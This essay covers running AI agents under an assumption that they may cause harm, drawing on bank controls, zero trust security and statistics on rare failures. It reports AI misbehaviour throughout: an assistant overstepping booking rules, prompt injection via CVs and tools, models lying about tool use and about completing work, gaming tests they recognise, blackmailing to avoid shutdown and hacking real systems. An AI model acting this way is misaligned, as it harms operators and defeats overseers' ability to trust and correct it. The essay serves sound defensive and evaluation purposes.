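# Operating AI systems on the assumption that they may cause harm

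## What it means to assume an AI system may cause harm

Some organisations run AI systems under the assumption of possible harm, a working rule that precautions must hold even if the system acts harmfully. They restrict what the system can reach, keep records of what it does, and have a person or a fixed rule check its most consequential actions before it takes them. They do this even with systems that nearly always behave well. The assumption is meant for the operator, the organisation that runs the system for its own purposes, whether or not it built the underlying model. The vendor is the organisation that trains or supplies the model.

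The assumption is a design rule, and people can adopt it without believing that the system is harmful, or even that it probably is. Banks have long worked this way. The OCC's *Internal Control* (2001), a handbook for examiners of US national banks, calls for two signatures on transactions above a set limit. It also says that nobody who authorises or records transactions should have custody of the assets, and that staff in sensitive posts must be absent for two consecutive weeks each year. A manager who asks for the second signature may be quite sure that the clerk is honest, and she would ask the same of a replacement she had never met. The regulator's reasons for these controls include preventing theft, but also catching mistakes that come from fatigue, carelessness or unclear instructions. A second signatory can stop a wrong payment without first working out why it was wrong.

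In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume discussed the oddity of acting on an assumption one does not believe. He accepted the maxim that whoever designs the checks of a constitution should suppose every man a knave, but found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He gave two reasons for keeping it. First, the sense of honour weakens in a large body, because a man's own party will applaud him for serving it, so the assumption is nearer the truth for assemblies than for individuals. Second, without checks, citizens depend on the good will of their rulers, which Hume thought was no security at all. Only the second reason carries over to AI without further evidence, because an operator who relies solely on a model's good behaviour is protected only while that behaviour lasts.

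For the same reason, a month without incidents does not refute the assumption. A clerk who never steals is evidence against the prediction that clerks steal, but not against the two-signature rule. Someone who opposes the rule has to argue that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Agents and how they go wrong

The assumption matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as email, code or payment systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, says that agents work towards outcomes with limited ongoing oversight, even when people have defined the objective loosely. It adds that they sometimes create subtasks or further agents. People still set the goals and permissions.

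For example, a firm might hand its routine buying to such an agent. The purchasing agent reads emails from suppliers, prepares orders and pays invoices. It handles 20,000 tasks a month, each ending in one payment, so it makes a payment about every two minutes, day and night. Nearly all the payments are correct. To do this work, the agent needs a mailbox, an account in the ordering system and the authority to send the firm's money to other people's bank accounts. The firm is the operator and buys the use of the model from a vendor.

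An AI agent could cause harm through a simple error, such as misreading a decimal point. It could also do so through misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer or operator did not intend. Misalignment includes cases much milder than deliberate scheming. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that, in August 2026, altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either action. Nothing in the account suggests malice; the assistant found a shortcut to the goal. A purchasing agent told to clear the overdue invoices by Friday might similarly pay the disputed ones too, which would clear the list but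 lose the money.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email, and the system follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system does so. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. Databases can keep commands separate from stored data, which allowed engineers to close off SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database through a web form. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training models to favour the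 real instructions or by marking outside material as data. But David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and he advises operators to reduce the damage an attack can do. His advice applies directly to the purchasing agent, which reads text from strangers all day.

### From stolen ciphers to assume breach

Engineers were designing for bad outcomes long before they had networks to defend. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces one version of this practice to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it, so security must rest on the key alone. Claude Shannon, who later gave the study of ciphers a theoretical basis, shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In both versions, the designer treats everything except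 the key as public, whether or not the enemy actually has the machine, and any further secrecy is a bonus.

For a long time, network security relied on the opposite assumption. Firms built a barrier around their internal network and trusted whatever was inside. A group called the Jericho Forum was already arguing for doing without the barrier in 2005, according to *Zero Trust Cybersecurity*, a short history from the US standards institute NIST. Five years later, in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, Kindervag (2010) mocked the industry's old wish for a network like an M&M, crunchy outside and soft in the middle. He called his alternative "zero trust", the name that stuck.

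Kindervag's leading case involved an insider. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, and he had access to clients' passwords. A crime ring paid him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up kept downloading reports until 2002. Neither his former employer nor the bureaus noticed. Ford Motor Credit, a customer, discovered the theft from its bills and victims' complaints. By then the ring had taken about 30,000 identities, and direct losses came to at least $2.7 million. Another of Kindervag's cases is closer to the purchasing agent. Cynthia Whitehead had access to a company's payroll, and her position allowed her to make payments. She reactivated more than a dozen former employees in the system, arranged wages for them and collected about $300,000 herself over three years.

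Kindervag concluded that security staff who said "trust but verify" mostly trusted and did little verifying. He wanted them to treat all network traffic as a threat until they had verified it, to inspect and log everything, and to apply least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. He also observed that people can see what a data packet contains but can't tell from it what the sender intends.

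The companion phrase "assume breach" means running a network as if an intruder were already inside it. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who headed the defensive side of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, commented that this was hardly news to people who took security seriously. The phrase itself appears in Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014), which announced a white paper about practices the company said it had followed for many years. Microsoft describes the idea as treating applications, services, identities and networks, including its own, as insecure and already compromised. It says it adopted the strategy after watching other organisations suffer breaches despite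 all their efforts at prevention, and not because of a breach of its own cloud services.

Because of this assumption, Microsoft has one full-time team that attacks its live systems without warning the engineers who run them, and another that has to detect the attacks, contain them and recover. The company still works on prevention but no longer relies on it alone.

The US government came to support zero trust after a breach that became known in 2015. Intruders had used stolen credentials to enter the network of the Office of Personnel Management, which held the background checks of federal staff, and had then moved from system to system. The breach exposed an estimated 22.1 million records. NIST blames the old network design, which could not stop intruders from moving between systems once they were inside. NIST published a general guide to zero trust in August 2020, and the NSA published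 its own guidance in February 2021.

### What the NSA asks a defender to do

The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) recommends zero trust for national security systems, the Defense Department and its industrial suppliers. The model has three principles. "Never trust, always verify" means treating every user, device, application and data flow as untrusted and giving each only the privileges it needs. "Assume breach" means operating as though an adversary were already present, so defenders deny access by default and log and monitor all configuration changes, resource use and traffic. "Verify explicitly" means deciding each request on several pieces of evidence, such as the user, device, location and time of day, rather than on a password alone. Microsoft (2023) lists least privilege as a separate principle, while the NSA includes it in the first, but the content is much the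 same.

The NSA also advises defenders to start with their most important data and services, then secure every path to them, and then decide who needs access. The purchasing firm would therefore start with its bank account and work outwards, treating the model as one of several things that can reach the money.

Two of the agency's examples show what identity checks can and cannot stop. In one, an attacker has stolen a user's password and tries it from an unfamiliar laptop. The laptop fails the device check, so the system refuses access and logs the attempt. In the other, the attacker has taken over a user's own machine, or is an authorised employee with bad intentions. The attacker passes every identity check, and the defender has to rely on the defences that come after those checks.

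| What the insider does | On a traditional network | On a zero trust network |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a real account on a known device | The login opens the internal network | The login also succeeds, but defenders treat the account and device as malicious until proven otherwise |
| Looks around for what is there | Much of the network is visible | Walls between segments hide most of it |
| Gains further privileges and moves to other machines | Being inside counts as a reason for trust | Segments block many routes, and each request for a sensitive resource meets a new check |
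| Opens and copies data | Vast stores are within reach | Role and policy limit what opens, and encryption may limit what the insider can do with it |
| Stays | The insider can persist unnoticed | Monitoring looks for unusual activity, so the response starts sooner |

The agency concedes that some compromise still happens in this case, but the defender loses less and someone reacts sooner. The approach also takes persistence, since staff may tire of assuming a breach every day.

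### Where the comparison with AI holds

The purchasing agent is in the insider's position from its first day. It logs in with a genuine account, from the right server, to do work the firm assigned. If it sends money to the wrong place, the bank receives an instruction that looks like the other 20,000 that month. Kindervag's remark about packets applies almost unchanged to the payment instruction, which contains an amount and an account number but not the agent's reasons for choosing them.

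Prompt injection makes the resemblance closer, because an attacker who sends a malicious email can use the agent's authority without stealing a password. David C therefore tells designers to treat anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools as possible damage, which applies the assume-breach principle to AI. Governments have also adopted much of the rest of the doctrine. In guidance on agents written with foreign partners and published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls for strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight, and advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

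The comparison also carries over a limitation. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), a retrospective from an association of security professionals, notes that access control keeps people from using access they shouldn't have but does not stop them from abusing access they legitimately hold. Whitehead was allowed to run payroll, just as the purchasing agent has to be able to pay. David C relays a rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A supplier has no authority to spend the firm's money, so under this rule an agent could not pay an invoice while reading it. The firm would have to split the job or accept some risk and limit it. If the firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

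### Where it breaks down

The security doctrine of "assume breach" is partly a forecast, unlike the assumption that an AI system may cause harm. The NSA holds that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened, and it had grounds for saying so. At the conference where Plunkett spoke, a former director of the agency said that an inspection of major computer systems had found intruders in every system of consequence. Nobody has comparable grounds for saying that most AI purchasing agents are already working against their owners. The AI version of the rule therefore has to rest on the weaker claim that harm is possible and that relying on a system's good behaviour alone gives little protection.

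A network intruder is hostile by definition, so defenders who find one know to throw it out. An AI model may have no hostile aim. The account that makes one bad payment also makes thousands of good ones, and the firm cannot remove it without stopping its own purchasing. Skilled intruders also plan around simple checks, whereas the assistant in the gym case was not hiding, and quite simple checks might have stopped it. An operator who copies network security wholesale therefore also copies its assumptions about the intruder. Applied to AI, these become the worst-case assumption, that the system pursues harm deliberately and competently. Researchers in AI control, who try to prevent serious harm even from a model that works against its safeguards, plan for something like this. Insider risk programmes, which cover employees' mistakes as well as their crimes, are a closer match for much of what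 a purchasing agent is likely to get wrong.

Controls on people also work partly by changing their incentives. Hume wanted checks that would make it in a knave's interest to act for the public good, and Kindervag expected employees who knew about the monitoring to behave better. Cummings got 14 years in prison, which other help-desk staff could take as a warning. An operator does not know what, if anything, would deter a model. It can use the same kinds of limits and logs that human institutions use, but it should not count on them as a deterrent.

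The last difference is that one model runs as many copies. A dishonest clerk is one person, but a flaw in the model is present in every copy that handles the firm's invoices. If an unusual layout leads one copy to read the wrong bank account number, the others will tend to do the same, and at a payment every two minutes the errors add up before anyone has looked. Copying also weakens the bank's old remedies. The second signature helps because the second clerk judges the payment separately, and the compulsory fortnight away helps because a different person takes over the books. A second copy of the same model, approving the first copy's payments, provides much less of this independence.

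## What a record of good behaviour shows

Suppose the purchasing agent completes 20,000 tasks in its first month and nobody finds a harmful payment. The firm's manager could fairly guess that there will be no harmful payments next month, but the record supports that guess less strongly than it seems to.

To see how strongly, treat each task as a trial with the same unknown probability p of causing harm. Assume also that the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the odds of the next. A single task then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n tasks in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a clean month a remarkable fluke. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

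(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects. If 1,500 patients take a painkiller and none reacts badly, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than one patient in 500 will. For the purchasing agent, the limit is 3 harmful tasks in 20,000. At that rate, the agent would average three harmful tasks a month, with nearly a one-in-five chance of five or more in the next month, and one month in twenty would have none.

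This limit is the worst rate that fits the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single best estimate by treating every value of p as equally likely at the start. After n clean trials, it puts the chance of failure on the next one at 1/(n + 2), or about one harmful task in the second month. On the same assumption, the chance that the second month will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A manager who had good reasons to trust the agent before it started can give better odds, but her confidence then comes mostly from those reasons and only slightly from the month's record. Whether one or three bad payments a month matter depends on their size and on what it would cost to catch them.

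### How low a rate testing can establish

The upper limit on the agent's rate of harm halves only when the clean record doubles in length. To show with 95% confidence that the agent harms fewer than one task in a million, the firm needs three million clean tasks in a row, which would take twelve and a half years. If there is one failure, it needs about 4.7 million tasks in total.

In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to software that lives depend on. A commonly quoted target for an airliner's flight controls was fewer than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that someone with no strong prior view who has watched a program run for a while without failing can give only about even odds that it will run for as long again. A few thousand hours of testing therefore cannot justify trust over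 a billion hours, unless the tester already believed that the program was about that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other grounds for such a belief, including experience with earlier programs, backup versions from separate teams, and mathematical proof, but judged that none of these could justify that much confidence.

AI vendors can run many copies of a model at once, an advantage that aircraft makers lacked. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. A large vendor could therefore, in principle, watch for failures much rarer than one in a million. But most of those queries are other customers' tasks, and the rule of three applies only if the trials resemble the tasks the firm cares about.

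### When next month is not like the last

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed each failure. If staff notice only a fraction d of harmful payments, the limit becomes 3/(dn). If they notice half, a clean month is compatible with six harmful tasks in the next. Suppliers may take weeks to complain about payments that went to someone else, and fraud can take years to surface, as the help-desk worker's theft of credit reports did. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then approves payments with the agent's authority. Detection is delayed because the logs look legitimate.

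Tasks change too. The firm takes on new suppliers, the year-end brings unusual invoices, and an outsider may discover that an AI system reads the mailbox. That last change is the hardest to account for statistically, because an attacker keeps trying emails until one works and then sends more like it, rather than picking them at random. A month in which nobody tried to trick the agent does not test how it responds to tricks, however many invoices it paid.

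The trials are also not independent, because the model's copies share their faults. Suppose the 20,000 invoices come from 400 suppliers, each of which sends 50 in its own layout, and the agent's errors depend only on the layout. The firm has then run 400 trials, not 20,000. Its limit is 3/400, and a month with 400 unfamiliar suppliers could bring three bad layouts and 150 bad payments. Real errors will depend only partly on layout, so the true limit is somewhere between 3 and 150 bad payments, and the firm can't tell where from the number of tasks.

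Finally, the vendor may replace the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives unusually detailed figures on misbehaviour in ordinary use. The researchers examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI grader checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies, and a forecast the researchers fixed before they looked at the results for GPT-5.4.

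| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" (using the browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
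| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

Between the two versions, lying about tools became about three times as common, while false claims of background work fell by half. Of the 20 rates, 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Some barely changed, so a record with the old version still has some value, but the firm can't know in advance which rates will stay the same. Calculator hacking was not a recognised problem before GPT-5.1. A cautious operator would restart its count of clean tasks whenever the vendor changes the model.

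Rates varied from week to week even with the same model. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one release than between neighbouring releases, although OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions at the time.

These rates can't be applied directly to the purchasing agent, because the sample left out business accounts, coding and access through the programming interface, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Most of the incidents were also far less serious than a lost payment. Still, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in about one reply in 390, and a purchasing agent could do the same by reporting that it had matched an invoice to an order when it had not.

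The counts may become less reliable. Graders often use the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers to spot deceptive behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers worry about losing this evidence. They found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Recorded misbehaviour could then fall only because graders see less of it.

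### Tests that the model recognises

The firm could stage the difficult cases instead of waiting twelve years. It might send the agent forged invoices, disputed bills and emails with hidden instructions, and see how it responds. Vendors run tests like these on a much larger scale. The results are useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would at work.

Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 the full transcripts of its own earlier runs and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from a test. For each of six groups of conventional tests, the copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. They gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations. Much of this accuracy came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

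Spotting a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In 26.8% of tests for scheming, the model wrote that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks and 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about the wider process of oversight more often, in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the cheating tests, but only 0.12% of real conversations.

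*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's own audits of its models, in which an investigator inspects the model's internal states and a judge scores the findings. The judge linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

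Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested makes a model look safer than it is, but the question remains unsettled. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspicion that a situation was fake. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if the suspicion had been restraining it,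 although suppressing those features may have disturbed other things as well.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six of their models behaving worse in tests than in comparable real use. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. A model's guess about what the tester wants can therefore distort the results, and may make its behaviour look either worse or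 better than it is in real use.

In this respect a clean month of real payments is better evidence than a clean month of staged ones, but real months contain few hard cases. A model may also mistake real payments for staged ones. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may adapt their behaviour as if they were being evaluated when they are not, and an unusual but genuine invoice might look staged. In its published constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic asks the model to behave as though the consequences may be real, and an operator would want that here.

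### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test normally records only whether the model failed, which wastes information. Jones and colleagues run the same query many times and measure the share of outputs that show the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that goes wrong once in 200 attempts will usually pass a single test. Across a large deployment such small chances add up. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

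1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 20,000 tasks and a chance of one in 10,000 on each, that comes to 86%.

A few bad queries usually account for much of the danger, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst query will be as the number of queries grows. They first convert each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then log S(ψ) should roughly follow a straight line, aψ + b, among the highest scores. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in a test of, say, 1,000 queries. To forecast the worst of 100,000, they extend the line to the point where S(ψ) equals one in 100,000.

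They first tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also made the models look safer than they were 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

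The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, across 100,000 sets of instructions for roles in sales, medicine and other fields. Their worst-case forecast missed the true probability by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions like these may not match what it does with real tools.

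A purchasing firm could borrow the idea by running each of 1,000 old invoices through the agent 100 times with payments switched off. If the agent picks the wrong account for an invoice three times in 100, a single check would probably have missed it. The method does not overturn Littlewood and Strigini's argument, because its forecasts beyond the sample depend on the researchers' assumption that the line stays straight where they have no data. They tested that assumption only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the sample, and always with queries of the same kind. The method therefore helps with forecasts for a larger number of similar tasks, but not for different kinds of task.

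Finding examples of a rare failure is harder than estimating its rate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen behaviour that is too rare for ordinary sampling. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until enough genuine examples turn up, then training a copy of the model on them. This baseline doesn't work for the rarest failures, because nobody has genuine examples to train on.

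Williams and colleagues made the forecasts in the table more directly. They took real conversations with the previous model, kept everything up to a user's latest message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted the misbehaviour. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated closely (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

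But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the old model's rates would continue. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system. They also concede that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

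Agents are harder to simulate, because their actions change things outside the conversation. OpenAI used another model to imitate the responses of files, programs and network services in about 120,000 coding sessions by its staff. When that model had a copy of the original code, past tool responses and some other aids, a judge could tell real runs from simulated ones no better than chance. A firm that receives a new version of its purchasing agent could do something similar by replaying last month's emails against a copy of its ordering system, to see how the new version handles last month's suppliers before trusting it with money.

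### Whether good behaviour carries over

In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed engineers in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to Claude 4's training in good conduct, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but the good behaviour did not fully carry over when a model could act through email and other tools. An operator who gives a well-behaved chatbot access to payments is likewise relying on good behaviour in conversation to carry over to the use of tools.

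The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 staged dilemmas much like the test, in which the assistant always resisted temptation. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the training examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples to about 1%. Yet training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

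Some other training carried over much better. In one set of examples, the user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. These examples were much less like the test than the staged dilemmas were, but they worked about as well with a twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Such gains lasted through later training. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their tests, which Claude Opus 4.5 achieved, does not guarantee safety in every situation.

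An operator comparing vendors should therefore ask how closely each test resembles the model's training. If the vendor trained the model against the test, a low rate of misbehaviour may reflect little more than that training. The same rate on a test unlike anything in the training is better evidence of how the model will behave in new situations.

Two other results support the hopeful view, at least when people know which failure they are trying to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten recognised failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents and built tests from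 what had gone wrong. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

Other evidence, some of it more recent, points the other way. In December 2026 Lindsey, writing about the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also cites real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

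Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three such incidents from security tests in the summer of 2026. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so these cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up, but it also blamed two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is relevant to a purchasing agent because its work consists of narrow tasks.

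The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Good training can improve behaviour well beyond the situations it covered, as the advice experiment showed, but researchers can't yet reliably predict how far. If the purchasing agent has handled routine invoices without problems for a year, that is good evidence that the same version of the model will handle routine invoices from the same suppliers properly. If the firm then lets the agent negotiate prices or approve new suppliers, the old record is much weaker evidence, and the firm should start a new one.

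## Deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost

A clean record gives the firm's manager some idea of how often the agent goes wrong, but she still has to decide what to do about it. She could have a clerk check each payment before it leaves the bank. The firm would then pay for every check, including thousands of checks on payments that had nothing wrong with them.

Call the cost of a precaution c per task, the probability that the task causes harm p, the resulting loss L, and the share of such losses that the precaution averts e. Without the precaution, the firm loses p × L per task on average. With it, the firm spends c and saves p × e × L, so the precaution pays when

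p × e × L > c

The break-even probability is the chance of harm at which the expected benefit equals the cost:

p = c/(eL)

Suppose a check costs $2 of the clerk's time and catches half of all bad payments. If a bad payment would lose $20,000, the break-even probability is 2/(0.5 × 20,000), or 1 in 5,000. For a loss of $200,000, it is 1 in 50,000. If one payment in 10,000 is bad, the $2 check saves an average of $1 on a $20,000 payment and $10 on a $200,000 payment. The check breaks even at $40,000, so the firm should check payments above that size and let the rest through.

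*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) arrives at the same all-or-nothing rule for human approval of an agent's actions, but only for errors that do not spread. If the agent saves a wrong account number in the supplier file, later payments to that supplier will go astray too. To allow for this, let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one of them, and β the strength with which errors spread. The average cost per action is then

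(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

When h is less than c, this cost is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), or at a = 1 if the formula gives a larger value. For the $20,000 payments, c is $2 and a check saves $1, which can stand in for h. If β is 1.5, a is one third, so the firm should check two-thirds of the payments it would otherwise have let through. Nobody has measured β for a purchasing agent, so only the direction of the change is useful, not the fraction.

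The other quantities can also change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that sending a person more actions to approve can make an agent less safe, so e may fall as checks are added. A check can also delay legitimate payments, and the cost of those delays belongs in c. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) includes a similar term in its break-even formula for legitimate payments that an automated system blocks.

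A manager can also use the formula to solve for whichever number she finds hardest to estimate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does this with an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen to lie beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without GPT-4, but only 60.0% of them were right, compared with 84.5%. Dividing 11.5 minutes by the difference of 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so the help was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. The whole task took 38 minutes without AI, so most people could see that the help wasn't worthwhile even if they didn't know exactly how long a wrong answer would take to fix.

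### When nobody knows the probability

The rate of one in 10,000 was an assumption. After a clean month, the manager can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is probably below 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. That may be enough, because she only needs to know whether the rate is above or below the break-even probability. For a $20,000 payment, the break-even probability is 1 in 5,000, so the check would cost more than it saves even at the highest rate that fits the record. For a $200,000 payment, the break-even probability is 1 in 50,000, and the firm would need 150,000 clean tasks, or seven and a half months' worth, before the record alone could justify dropping the check.

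Her answer for the smaller payments could easily change. If staff notice only half of the harmful payments, the limit doubles to about 1 in 3,300, and the check might be worth its cost. But a wrong decision costs little when p is close to the break-even point. At 1 in 3,300, a $2 check saves about $3.

Uncertainty matters more when the possible loss is large. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft makers, offers two ways to handle critical data that a maker cannot validate. The maker can build in extra caution or show that its conclusion holds across the plausible range of values. The purchasing firm can take the second approach by trying the formula with the lowest and highest rates it thinks credible. If both give the same answer, the firm doesn't need to agree on a rate.

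### When every copy fails at once

An average loss doesn't show whether a firm faces many small losses or one enormous one. Suppose two firms each have $30 million in an account and no other funds. One loses two payments of $20,000 every month. The other loses nothing in most years, but about once in 62 years a problem with its agent empties the account in a day. Both lose about $480,000 a year on average. The first can budget for this, while the second has about a 15% chance of going bankrupt within ten years.

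Copies of one model make the second pattern more likely than it would be with a roomful of clerks. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far copies err together by having them bet on the answers to factual questions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The researchers then estimated how many independent forecasters N such copies are worth:

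N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were no better, because the formula's result cannot exceed 1/ρ. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

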